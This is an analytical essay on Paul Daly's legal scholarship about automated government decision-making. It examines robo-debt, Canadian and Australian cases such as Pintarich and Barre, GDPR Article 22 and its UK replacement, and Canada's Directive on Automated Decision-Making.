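# Paul Daly's "Artificial Administration" and accountability for automated government decisions

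## What does Daly mean by artificial administration, and by what standards does he judge it?

Paul Daly uses "artificial administration" to mean government decision-making in which automated procedures replace or displace human officials. Daly studies administrative law, the rules courts enforce on how public bodies may use their powers. He is mostly interested in routine decisions, such as which visa application needs a closer look, which taxpayer to pursue, and whether a benefit claimant has been overpaid. He asks when officials may properly rely on machines to make these decisions or help make them.

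Daly holds the University Research Chair in Administrative Law & Governance at the University of Ottawa and previously taught at Montréal and Cambridge. Much of his work on automation first appeared on his blog, Administrative Law Matters. By his own count, on the blog's *Bio* page, courts in six countries have cited his scholarship, including the blog, more than 200 times. He has appeared as counsel in courts up to the Supreme Court of Canada and sits part-time on the Environmental Protection Tribunal of Canada. He is suspicious of technologists, though the University of Ottawa says he has experience as a "data-analytics entrepreneur" himself.

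Daly presented the idea at a socio-legal conference in Leeds on 4 April 2019 and blogged about it the same day. That year he also presented it at Oxford, under the title "A Clash of Norms", and at a training seminar for Canada's Federal Court, according to Daly's list of *Speaking engagements*. He released a working paper in November 2019. In July 2020 he announced that Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council would fund a full project, and in 2023 he drew the work together in an article for the *Australian Journal of Administrative Law & Practice*. The same year Daly, Tomlinson and Raso (2023), in *Administrative Law in the Digital World*, urged administrative lawyers to learn the language of technologists if they want any influence over the systems governments buy. Judging by the titles, the subject grew from "administrative justice" in the Leeds talk and "administrative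 law" in the working paper to include both, along with accountability, in the funded project and the 2023 article.

### What the term covers

Daly's definition has two parts. The first, from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, describes a "sociotechnical ensemble", meaning technology and working processes taken together, that mines a large volume of digital data for patterns, turns the patterns into predictions and applies the predictions to new data. *Algorithmic regulation* (Yeung, 2018) has a somewhat different subject, systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continuously collecting data. The second part is Daly's own. He explained in the Leeds post, *Big Data in Public Administration*, that his term evokes the "replacement or displacement of human decision-makers by automated procedures".

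Predictive systems fit both halves of Daly's definition. His project description, *Artificial Administration*, lists several from Canada. The revenue agency used predictive analytics to understand how taxpayers behave when they owe tax. The employment department scored cases by risk to choose which overpayments to investigate. Press reports in 2017 described an immigration system in development that would use models built from thousands of past applications to recommend accepting or refusing new ones.

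Software that applies fixed rules fits less well. Daly's example of a harmless algorithm is the one that allocates primary school places in Cambridge, "uncontroversially and straightforwardly" as he puts it. His own children's school ranked applicants in six groups:

1. children in care;
2. children in the catchment area with a sibling at the school;
3. other children in the catchment area;
4. children from outside it with a sibling at the school;
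5. children from outside it whose own catchment school was full;
6. children from outside it who lived nearest.

Within each group, priority went to the child living closest in a straight line. A parent with this list and a map can work out the result, and can identify the error if somebody measured from the wrong house. The procedure involves no data mining or prediction. Daly says an algorithm in this sense is no more mysterious than a recipe.

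Yet Daly also applies his term to a system nearly as simple. Under the "robo-debt" scheme, the Australian government recovered supposed welfare overpayments by dividing a person's annual income into 26 equal fortnightly amounts and comparing this average with what the person had declared. This is arithmetic and involves no pattern-finding. Daly nonetheless called his post on the scheme *Artificial Administration in Action*. The scheme fits his own half of the definition because officials no longer checked the figures, and his usage gives this displacement of people more weight than the mining of data.

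### Gains and risks

Daly does not oppose automation. He accepts that it can cut costs, improve accuracy and reduce the influence of officials, who have cognitive biases. He also points out that governments have long used computers, citing a British statute of 1998 that provided for computers to make social security decisions, with an official responsible for them.

Whether a given system delivers these gains has to be tested against evidence, and some of the evidence Daly later collected was unfavourable. In *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, an August 2020 post, he discussed British councils that had abandoned software for flagging risky benefit claims. One council found that the software often marked low-risk claims as high-risk, and another found that it made no difference to the work. Daly allowed that the software might still have cleared many claimants who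 would otherwise have waited for an investigation.

Daly worries most about opacity. He relies on a 2016 article by Paul Dourish, who describes three layers of opacity in algorithms and credits the analysis to Jenna Burrell. First, companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets. Second, few people have the training to read an algorithm. Third, in machine learning, where software derives its own patterns from examples, there may be no rule that a person could understand. Dourish gives the example of handwriting recognition, where nobody has programmed in the shape of a letter "g" and the system has only statistical regularities drawn from thousands of samples.

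Each layer calls for a different response. An audit can overcome secrecy. It can also overcome the shortage of skill, but that requires trusting the auditors, and Dourish mentions Enron as a reason for caution. He thought an audit could do nothing about machine-learned patterns. He also distinguished explaining a system from explaining a result. Twitter's engineers knew which factors their "trending topics" algorithm weighed, but they could not say why the Occupy Wall Street protests had never trended. Someone refused a visa is in much the same position if they want to know why their application failed and the department can explain only how its system works.

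Daly sums this up by calling machine learning "deliberately opaque". This overstates the case, because only one of the three layers, secrecy, is deliberate. Only the last layer is specific to machine learning; a government can keep a fixed-rule program just as secret.

The Leeds post describes four further risks. One is that flawed data produce flawed results, which can then reinforce the flaw. The British visa "streaming tool", which Daly discussed in 2020, sorted applications into red, amber and green partly by nationality. Officials examined red applications more closely and refused more of them, and those refusals then counted as evidence against the same nationalities. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones. These figures alone don't show how much of the gap the tool caused, because some red applications may have been weaker to begin with.

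Daly also worries that few people can understand how machine learning works, whereas an outsider can master the legislative process by studying Erskine May, the manual of British parliamentary procedure. The experts could form a "separate and superior caste", which need not include the officials who run the systems.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow a computer's recommendation instead of judging for themselves. It matters to Daly's subject because the usual reassurance about automated government is that a person takes the final decision, which does little to reassure if that person nearly always agrees with the computer's recommendation. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* describes a British department that conceded in its own risk assessment that staff might simply accept a tool's suggestion. The public may be prone to automation bias too. Many Australians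 accepted the averaged income figure that the robo-debt portal showed them, and Daly suggests that some presumed it was accurate, while others no longer had the records to contest it.

The last of the four is privacy. Predictive systems need a constant supply of personal information, and people can rarely give meaningful consent to its collection. Prediction also changes what the information is for. Daly quotes the geographers Rob Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault, who wrote that a person's "data shadow" now "precedes them" as well as following them, so that the state may police conduct that never occurs.

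### Correlation and reasons

Daly sees a conflict between two professional cultures behind the separate risks. Technologists, as he portrays them, trust correlation. If people with certain characteristics default on their taxes more often, technologists consider that enough to act on, without knowing why. His example is a 2008 article in *Wired* by Chris Anderson, who declared that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". Lawyers want causes and reasons. For them, an official who refuses a benefit should be able to point to something about this claimant, under this statute, that warrants refusal, and it is not enough that the claimant's file resembles other people's bad files.

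The account of the technologists is thin because it rests on one magazine polemic and one or two similar books. The account of the lawyers also conflates causation with justification. A cause explains why something happened, whereas a justification shows why a decision was right, and courts mostly ask officials for justifications. Daly seems to have moved toward justification himself. The 2020 project description does not mention causation, and it contrasts the "solution-driven boosterism" of Silicon Valley with a "culture of justification", meaning the expectation that those who hold public power will give reasons for how they use it.

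Other scholars had suggested that legal values might have to bend to the choice of software. Daly answered that both sides can compromise, and that designers could adopt the lawyers' norms of justification, transparency and intelligibility, which he takes from a 2008 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada. Designers have room to do this because people make choices at every stage, including what data to collect and which features of it to use. Daly gives them several reasons to adopt the norms. People are more likely to accept systems that respect them, following them shows concern and respect for individuals, and they have survived long use. A system that ignores administrative law will also produce unlawful decisions.

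Lawfulness is the strongest motive because it doesn't require agreement about values. How far the proposal can go depends on why the software is opaque. A department can refuse to buy software whose maker insists on secrecy, but it would find it harder to get reasons from a system whose patterns nobody can put into words. In the abstract of the 2019 working paper, also called *Artificial Administration*, Daly attributed the tension between law and technology mostly to technology that is "inexplicable in human terms". Robo-debt does not support that view. Anyone could explain dividing by 26, yet the scheme was still a scandal, so intelligible software is not enough.

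### Lawfulness and morality

Daly judges automated decisions by two standards, lawfulness and morality. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a summary of the 2023 article, he describes lawfulness as the concern of administrative law and morality as the concern of administrative justice.

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful. When someone challenges a decision about a visa or a pension, for example, the judge considers whether the official had the legal power to act, followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable conclusion. The judge does not decide afresh whether the person should get the visa or pension. If the decision was unlawful, the official usually has to decide again.

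Administrative justice is a wider standard. Daly borrows a definition from the UK Administrative Justice Institute that covers how public bodies treat people, whether their decisions are correct, whether their procedures are fair and what chances people have to challenge them. His word for this, "morality", is broader than what he means, which is the quality of the state's dealings with an individual. In 2020 he called the same thing legitimacy.

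Daly's discussion of the 2020 British exam results shows that he judges legality and justice separately. The pandemic had made exams impossible, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, produced grades with an algorithm that drew on schools' past results. Critics had warned that an able pupil at a historically weak school might get a lower grade than they deserved. Daly thought a legal challenge for systemic unfairness was conceivable. But he argued that even if Ofqual could "get away with it" in law, the process was deficient as a matter of justice, because pupils could not appeal to a person who could review an aberrant grade and replace it with a better one.

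### Mashaw's three models

Daly makes the second standard more specific by drawing on Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar whose 1983 book *Bureaucratic Justice* studied disability claims. Mashaw distinguished three models of administrative justice. Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged back applies for a disability pension.

Under *bureaucratic rationality*, an official collects the medical forms and earnings record, checks them against set criteria, and grants or refuses the pension. The aim is to decide thousands of such claims correctly at a tolerable cost. Under *professional treatment*, a doctor or social worker handles the claim, following professional norms on what to ask and how to apply the law to the answers. The claimant may receive physiotherapy and advice about lighter work as well as a decision on the pension. Under *moral judgment*, the claimant puts the case to an independent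 and impartial adjudicator, who also hears the department's side and then decides.

Michael Adler found the scheme incomplete and wanted to add models drawn from newer styles of public management. Daly replied that these concern how agencies run themselves more than how they deal with individuals. Margaret Doyle and Nick O'Brien object that the approach is too individualistic, which Daly disputes in *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models*. Daly uses the models to examine new ways of making decisions, and his *The Ages of Administrative Law* cites other scholars who value them for the same reason.

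Daly argues that automation tends to push decisions towards bureaucratic rationality. Programmers have to settle beforehand which facts count and what follows from each. After that, in the words of the sociologist A. Aneesh, the technology "automatically determines the range of possible action". The warehouse worker can enter a diagnosis and a wage, but if the form has no place for the fact that he cares for a disabled brother, the decision ignores it, and there is no longer a social worker who might ask. This does no harm when allocating school places, because nobody wants a professional's intuition about which child should get in, but it is a problem when a decision needs judgement and the program leaves no room for it.

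Robo-debt is Daly's main illustration. When a person's annual tax record did not match the fortnightly earnings they had declared, staff at Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, used to phone the employer to find out why. The new scheme made recipients explain the mismatch themselves through an online portal, in some cases for earnings as far back as 2010. If they could not, it averaged their annual income across every fortnight of the year. A casual worker who earned $26,000 in half a year and truthfully declared no earnings while on benefits for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, and so to have hidden $1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights on benefits. Cases rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Centrelink had not modelled beforehand how many debts the method would overstate.

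Daly reads this as professional treatment giving way to bureaucratic rationality, though he grants that poor design was partly to blame and offers the reading as only "one way" to see the problem. His reading is open to question, because an official who telephones an employer to confirm a payslip is gathering relevant information and deciding on it, which is how Daly describes the bureaucratic model. On that view, the old system was already bureaucratic, and the new one failed by the bureaucratic standard of accuracy. Software that used real fortnightly payslips would have been just as bureaucratic and would have avoided the false debts that averaging created. Daly's reading fits the treatment of vulnerable people better. Centrelink exempted people it had flagged as vulnerable, but an algorithm could not recognise someone who was close to being vulnerable and not yet flagged, while an official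 on the telephone might have.

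## Which existing legal doctrines can govern an automated decision?

In the abstract of his 2019 paper, Daly calls the existing norms of administrative law a useful first step in deciding where government should use information technology. He also thinks opaque software undermines the safeguards of "legality, rationality and procedural propriety". Procedural propriety, also called procedural fairness, is the duty to tell people the case against them, hear them and decide without bias. Canadian courts deal with rationality under the heading of reasonableness. Judges developed all three safeguards with human officials in mind.

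### Legality

When a statute gives a power to a minister or a particular officer, that person generally may not sub-delegate it (pass it on to somebody else) unless the statute allows this. The rule keeps decisions with the people whom the legislature chose and can hold responsible. No large department could work if courts applied the rule strictly, and Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, describes the British version as permissive and now allowing a good deal of delegation.

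It is not obvious whether a computer counts as a delegate, like a junior clerk, or as a tool, like a calculator. If the software applies fixed rules, a department can fairly say that its officials made the decision when they set the rules. That answer is weaker if the software derives patterns from past cases, because no official chose those patterns. A Canadian court avoided the question in a visa case reported by Law360 Canada. It found that an officer had made the decision and that software had only assembled material for it.

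Some legislatures have authorised automated decisions by statute. Britain did so for social security in 1998, and Canada's immigration statute now has a similar provision. Daly infers that the drafters worried about sub-delegation. He doubts that these provisions achieve much, since a department with permission to use a computer must still act fairly and reasonably. They are still common in Australia. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a count from July 2017 that found 29 federal provisions, across 11 agencies, allowing computers to make decisions on an officer's behalf.

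Daly also sees such provisions as a way to answer the argument, which he takes from an Australian tax case, that a machine's decision is not a decision at all.

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed payment with Pintarich by telephone. Celantano thought they had agreed that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich seems to have thought that one payment would settle everything. Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent a letter he had not read. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a "payout figure" that included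 interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on the last day. The office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only a small part of the interest.

Pintarich argued the letter was itself a decision to waive the rest, and that the office could not decide the same question twice. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much.

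Pintarich therefore remained liable for most of the interest and also had to pay the tax office's legal costs. Justice Kerr, who dissented, pointed out that the bank might also have lost, because it had seen the letter before making the loan. The office that sent the letter lost nothing. The majority's test is uncomfortable because only the agency knows what its officer was thinking, so the person who receives a letter cannot tell whether a decision lies behind it. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, given how many departments already relied on automated systems. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. To him the case was no different from one in which an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake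 in it and signs without checking.

The High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, which Huggins considers a missed opportunity.

*Pintarich* has less bearing on machine decisions than Daly's short account suggests. A person sent the wrong letter; no computer weighed up whether to waive the interest. The majority also accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every issue. But if a court applied that description to a refusal that software produced by itself, the person refused might have nothing to challenge, because no mental process would lie behind the refusal and Australia's federal review statute generally requires a final, operative decision. Daly is probably right that a statute authorising the software would defeat the argument that no decision was made. Such a statute might not have helped Pintarich, though, because a provision that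 lets a computer decide about interest does not obviously cover a template that prints letters. He might have done better by arguing that the letter created a contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The judges raised both arguments at the appeal hearing but ruled that it was too late to add them.

### Fettering

An official who has discretion must exercise it. Officials may adopt a policy to guide them, but if they apply it so rigidly that nobody's circumstances could make a difference, they unlawfully fetter their discretion. Daly's discussion of this rule in his project description is his most developed application of an existing doctrine to machines.

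The rule allows an official who handles many similar applications to write detailed guidelines for treating like cases alike. Daly thinks that once people have designed the guidelines, a machine could apply them with no human oversight. But an official must normally listen to anyone who asks for an exception. Daly derives three further requirements from this duty: the applicant must be able to understand the technology, the official dealing with the applicant must understand it too, and that official must have the expertise and authority to modify it.

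The rule against fettering discretion can govern an automated decision. Suppose a statute says that a department "may" give emergency grants to tenants who face eviction. The department decides to refuse anyone with more than $3,000 in the bank, and uses software to apply the limit. Helen Marsh has $4,100 but owes $2,000 of it for her mother's funeral. The software refuses her application, and she writes to explain the debt. An official must then read her letter, see that the savings limit caused the refusal, and be able to pay her anyway. If the payment system rejects every claim that the software has refused, the department has fettered its discretion, however sympathetic the official may be.

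Now suppose the department replaces the savings limit with a model trained on past applications, which gives Marsh a low score. She can still describe her circumstances, but she does not know which of them matter, or whether her bank balance affected the score. The official who opens her letter may not know either. Daly observes that in the older cases people could understand the rigid policy and say why it should not apply to them. He expects that this will generally not be true of artificial administration.

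Daly's last requirement is stricter than necessary if it means that a front-line official must be able to alter the software. The rule against fettering discretion protects the individual case, so the power to override one result should be enough. A department would have good reasons not to let front-line officials change the model for everybody.

The power to override does little if officials never use it, and automation bias makes this a real danger. In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, McCann (2023) similarly argues that the algorithm has no discretion of its own but can reduce the discretion of the people around it. The doctrine is also limited to cases where the statute leaves something to the official's judgement. If legislation itself fixed the $3,000 limit, Marsh would have no exception to ask for.

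### Procedural fairness

People can answer the case against them only if they know what it is. Daly argues that they must have a meaningful opportunity to respond as well as notice of the case. When a computer has produced part of the case, the practical question is how much the department has to reveal about how the computer produced it.

The Supreme Court of Canada faced that question in *May v Ferndale Institution* (2005), one of two prison cases that Daly cites as early examples of courts dealing with algorithms. The prison service had moved five prisoners serving life sentences from minimum to medium security after a review that used a computerised rating scale. It did not accuse them of any new misconduct. The prisoners could find out which factors the scale used, but the service did not give them the scoring matrix, which showed how many points each factor carried and how the points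 produced a final rating. Without it they could not check the arithmetic or argue that a factor had counted for too much. The majority held that the service had breached the demanding duty of disclosure in the prisons statute and that the transfers were unlawful.

The ruling is useful to anyone facing a points-based system because it requires disclosure of the method as well as the inputs. It is harder to apply to machine learning. The prison service could have disclosed a table that a prisoner could work through by hand. A department that disclosed the many thousands of numerical weights inside a trained model would provide more information than that table but a poorer explanation of the decision.

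Fairness also requires an unbiased decision-maker. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable observer would suspect that the official had a stake in the outcome or had already made up their mind. Software has no stake in the outcome, but it may treat one group very unfairly if it makes more mistakes about that group than about another. The traditional test for bias fits this problem badly because the problem is one of accuracy.

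The second of Daly's prison cases, *Ewert v Canada* (2018), shows another way to deal with inaccuracy. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to estimate the risk that prisoners posed. Nobody had shown that the tools were valid for Indigenous people, and the service had kept using them for years after learning of the concern. The Supreme Court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims but ruled that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools had misjudged him, which would have been very difficult, because the statute made the service responsible for checking accuracy. A person dealing with a welfare or immigration department could rely on the same reasoning only if a similar duty bound that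 department.

### Reasonableness

Canadian judges review the substance of most official decisions using the method the Supreme Court set out in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v Vavilov* (2019). The judge should begin with the reasons the official gave, and should not first work out the best answer and then measure the official's answer against it. The reasons must follow a rational chain of analysis and fit the relevant facts and law, and the challenger has to show that their shortcomings are serious.

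This focus on reasons fits Daly's argument, since he values them partly because they promote accuracy, consistency and transparency. The focus also shows what is lost when software cannot give reasons. Lang (2021), in *Reviewing algorithmic decision making in administrative law*, warns that people subject to some kinds of decision may not get the reasons they are owed.

Daly's main example of review working well is *Barre v Canada*, which the Federal Court (2022) decided under the *Vavilov* approach. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh had won refugee status in Canada in 2017 and 2018. Both said they were Somalis who feared the militant group Al-Shabaab, and neither had identity documents from Somalia. In October 2020 the Minister of Public Safety applied to cancel their status. The government alleged that they were two Kenyan women who had entered Canada on study permits shortly before the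 refugee claims, and it produced charts placing photographs of the students beside those of the refugees.

The women suspected that the border agency had found the matches with Clearview AI's facial recognition software. They asked the refugee tribunal to exclude the photographs, arguing that such software was unreliable, especially for women of colour. They cited a 2018 study, *Gender Shades*, which found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. That study tested whether software could tell men from women, which is a different task from matching two photographs of one person. Better evidence was available from American government tests of 189 facial recognition systems, which found more false matches for Black women when the software searched a database for a face (Christian 2024, *The New Jim Crow*).

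The minister relied on the Privacy Act to refuse to disclose how the agency had compared the photographs. The tribunal accepted this. It also said the agency "would certainly not" have used Clearview, because the company had stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020. The tribunal found "great similarities" between the photographs and cancelled both women's status.

Justice Go set the decision aside. The tribunal had cited a section of the Privacy Act that concerns information the federal police gather while policing a province, but there was no evidence that they had been involved, and the government's lawyer conceded the point in court. Clearview's departure in 2020 also proved little, because the photographs dated from 2016 and 2017 and the tribunal had never asked when the agency compared them. Go contrasted the case with an earlier one in which the government had explained that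 a senior analyst compared the pictures, whereas here the tribunal had simply taken the minister's word.

The tribunal's own comparison of the faces was also inadequate. In Hosh's case, it did not say what great similarities it had found or how they went beyond features common among people of the same ethnic background, and it did not address the differences she had pointed out. It had also ignored evidence against the theory that the Kenyan students had vanished on arrival, including an email in which one of them deferred her studies to January 2017.

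The women won a reconsideration by the tribunal. Go did not find that they were Somali, and she made an order protecting the two students' privacy because they might well be different people from the women. She also did not find that the agency had used facial recognition. She wrote only that the reliability of the photographs might be in doubt *if* software had produced them, although Christian writes that the court accepted that the agency had used the technology, and Daly refers to the tribunal's "reliance on software". She also wrote that the tribunal should have asked about the method even if a human analyst had made the match. Settlement AtWork's *Did Canada use facial-recognition software to strip two refugees of their status* reports that border officials have maintained that they do not use the technology in immigration enforcement.

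Daly can fairly call this a positive story. The court needed only to notice that the tribunal had accepted important evidence without asking where it came from, which it could do without understanding any software or even knowing whether there was any. But the case suited the *Vavilov* method, because a human tribunal had written reasons and a judge could find gaps in them. The government argued in court that the common law protects the secrecy of investigations, and Go rejected the argument partly because the tribunal had never relied on it. A tribunal that dealt properly with secrecy and described the faces in more detail might reach the same result from the same photographs, and its decision might be upheld.

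The challenger also has to object in time. The Federal Court (2023) heard a similar dispute in *Abdulle v Canada*, where an appeal tribunal had doubted the identity of a refugee claimant, Nadia Saed Abdulle. She told the court that the government must have used Clearview to match her face to a Kenyan woman's. Abdulle lost. The Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA) notes that, unlike Barre and Hosh, she had not asked for disclosure before the case reached court.

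## Why does Daly think statutes, policies and courts fall short?

Legal doctrines protect people only if something makes officials follow them. In his 2023 article, Daly considers how legislation, internal government policy and judicial review could do this for automated systems. He asks how well each can assess whether a department acts lawfully and morally, and what happens to a department that doesn't. He finds important limitations in all three.

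### Statutes

Daly finds very little legislation about government software. He questions how much the provisions that authorise computer decisions achieve in law. He also writes that such authorisation "does not speak to administrative justice at all", so a department can comply with it fully and still treat people badly.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further. It covers governments as well as companies and lets people correct errors in their data. Article 22 also gives them a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators can enforce the GDPR with orders and fines, though each country decides whether they can fine public bodies.

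Daly thinks Article 22 of the GDPR constrains governments less than it appears to. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if software recommends refusing a benefit and an official confirms the refusal, the official's involvement may take the decision outside the article. There are also exceptions, including when the person consents, or when EU or national law authorises the decision and provides "suitable measures" to protect the person. Governments can write that law themselves, and Daly observes that many safeguards could count as suitable. He adds that the GDPR gives no free-standing right to a human decision, or to an explanation beyond general information about the system.

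The EU's Court of Justice has since made the rules stricter. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a computed credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits official who nearly always follows a risk score, in which case automation bias would bring the decision within Article 22. In February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract, the court held that people who fail such checks can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Daly's account of the right to an explanation is therefore out of date, but governments can still authorise automated decisions by law.

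Britain has moved the other way. It kept Article 22 after Brexit, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, such as health records. When a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone, the safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

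Article 22C therefore provides the human review that Daly found missing from the GDPR, but it does not expressly require a prior hearing or reasons for the individual decision. It also applies only if no human had a "meaningful" part in the decision, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes that later secondary legislation may define that word. The British visa streaming tool would probably have fallen outside Article 22C because officials still made the decisions.

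Daly also objects to legislation more generally, calling it "a poor fit for an inherently dynamic phenomenon". A detailed code can preserve requirements that new technology has made obsolete. The history of Article 22 supports him only in part. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) points out that EU law already regulated automated decisions before the GDPR, under a 1995 directive. Judges could still apply such an old rule to modern credit scoring because they were free to interpret the word "decision". The British Parliament has shown that a legislature can rewrite the rule and leave details for ministers to fill in later. Its decision to loosen the restrictions was political and had little to do with the rigidity of statutes.

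### Canada's directive

Soft law, meaning policies and guidelines that steer officials without the force of legislation, is easier to revise than statutes. Daly's main example is Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. The directive requires the senior official in charge of a program to assess the risks of an automated system, publish the results and take precautions in proportion to those risks.

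The assessment is a questionnaire in which Daly counted 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation. By May 2026 there were 65 and 41, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, including 52 for the system's impact and 55 for its data. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies to the system. The precautions in the table come from the April 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

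| Level | Score | Likely effects | Must a person make the final decision? | Special approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | No | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | No | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | Yes | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | Yes | Treasury Board |

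Suppose a department uses software to assess requests to film for a day in a national park. Someone wrongly refused would lose an afternoon and could apply again, so the system would probably be at Level I. The department could let the software decide alone, without any expert review, and would only have to publish a general explanation of common results.

Software that recommends whether to deport someone who has lived in Canada for twenty years would probably be at Level IV. The department would have to consult at least two experts, publish their findings or a summary, train its staff repeatedly and get the Treasury Board's approval. An official would make the final decision, and the person would receive an explanation of any decision to deport them.

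Under the scoring rules, good work on privacy and data quality can remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 of the 169 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II, where the requirement does not apply. Officials who do not know an answer are also instructed to choose the option with the lowest score, so a system can get a lower risk score because officials do not know about a risk.

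Daly calls the directive a helpful framework but doubts that it ensures either lawfulness or justice. He credits several of his objections to Teresa Scassa's 2021 article *Administrative Law and the Governance of Automated Decision-Making*. One is that the directive does not account for problems of sub-delegation. But it requires officials to consult lawyers from the start of a project, and the questionnaire includes a question about whether the project needs new legal authority, so someone should at least notice the problem.

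Daly adds that departments owe people an individual explanation only for a negative decision, so nobody has to explain an approval that resulted from bias. He also thinks that by focusing on notice, the directive understates the duty to let people respond. Both criticisms hold for the 2023 text. It requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but only after it has gone against them.

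Scassa also points out that the directive requires a human decision-maker only at the higher levels. Daly objects that a decision the directive treats as low-impact may still call for professional treatment or moral judgment, and gives robo-debt as an example. He suggests that the scheme might not have counted as high-impact because a government can cancel or refund a debt. That is possible, but besides reversibility the questionnaire covers economic interests, dignity and service to disadvantaged groups, and honest answers on these would have raised the score.

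Officials might also have decided that they did not need to fill in the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (June 2025) exempts systems that "automate calculations", and a department could describe dividing by 26 that way. The department would be wrong, because the averaging replaced staff who used to investigate each mismatch, and the directive covers systems that replace human judgement. But the department itself would assess whether the directive covered its scheme.

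Daly also cites Scassa for the criticism that the directive neglects automation bias. The 2023 text requires that staff get enough training to review and oversee a system, but courses are compulsory only from Level III. Training may help officials notice a bad recommendation, but it does not give them the time or incentive to reject it.

In May 2023 Daly criticized the directive for covering only external services, those that departments provide to the public, but the Treasury Board had removed that limit the month before. It did so after the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended including internal services. The guide now lists résumé-screening software as an example of a system the directive covers. Daly was right that the directive generally does not apply to older systems, though a system from before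 April 2020 must comply if a department significantly modifies it.

The directive still does not apply to the provinces, and it excludes more of the federal government than Daly mentioned. The Government of Canada lists the Canada Revenue Agency as excluded, so the directive does not cover the agency's predictive analysis of people who owe tax, one of Daly's original examples of artificial administration. It also does not apply to national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they can.

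Daly's most important objection, that the directive is not binding and provides no sanctions, is overstated. The consequences section of the 2023 text lets the Treasury Board take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, and it refers to consequences for both institutions and individuals. But the government decides whether to punish itself. Someone who discovers that a department never published its assessment has no obvious way to force it to, though a judge might count the omission against the department. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees compliance, also helps departments answer the questionnaire. In 2024 it proposed that departments submit signed compliance reports, according to its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

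Daly expects some of these problems to remain after any amendment. A directive that covers every department and every kind of technology has to be general, so it will lack the detail that a particular system needs.

### Courts

A court can set aside a decision at the request of the person it harmed, as happened in *Barre*. But someone must have a decision to challenge and a reason to challenge it. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort certain visa and sponsorship applications. The software automatically approves eligibility in simple cases and leaves more complex ones to officers. Successful applicants have no reason to sue, so a court is unlikely to examine the automated approvals.

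Courts also rarely review how an agency chooses its targets. If software picks out a business for investigation, the agency owes the business no duty of fairness until it takes concrete steps towards a penalty. Daly accepts that a court might intervene given evidence that the agency was targeting a particular group, but outsiders can seldom get that evidence. The directive covers more here, because the guide counts launching an investigation into somebody's conduct as an administrative decision.

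Judicial review is also normally confined to the record, meaning the material before the official at the time of the decision. Suppose an immigration officer used to receive a hundred files, of which sixty were simple. Triage software now approves those sixty, and she sees only the other forty. Daly suspects that she may begin to examine every file more severely, and may even start out inclined to refuse. The record of a refusal would contain the application and her reasons, but it would not show whether triage had made her stricter. Daly has no evidence that officers have become stricter, and he admits that this is very difficult to know. Somebody could compare refusal rates for similar files before and after triage began, but a judge hearing one applicant's case does not have those figures.

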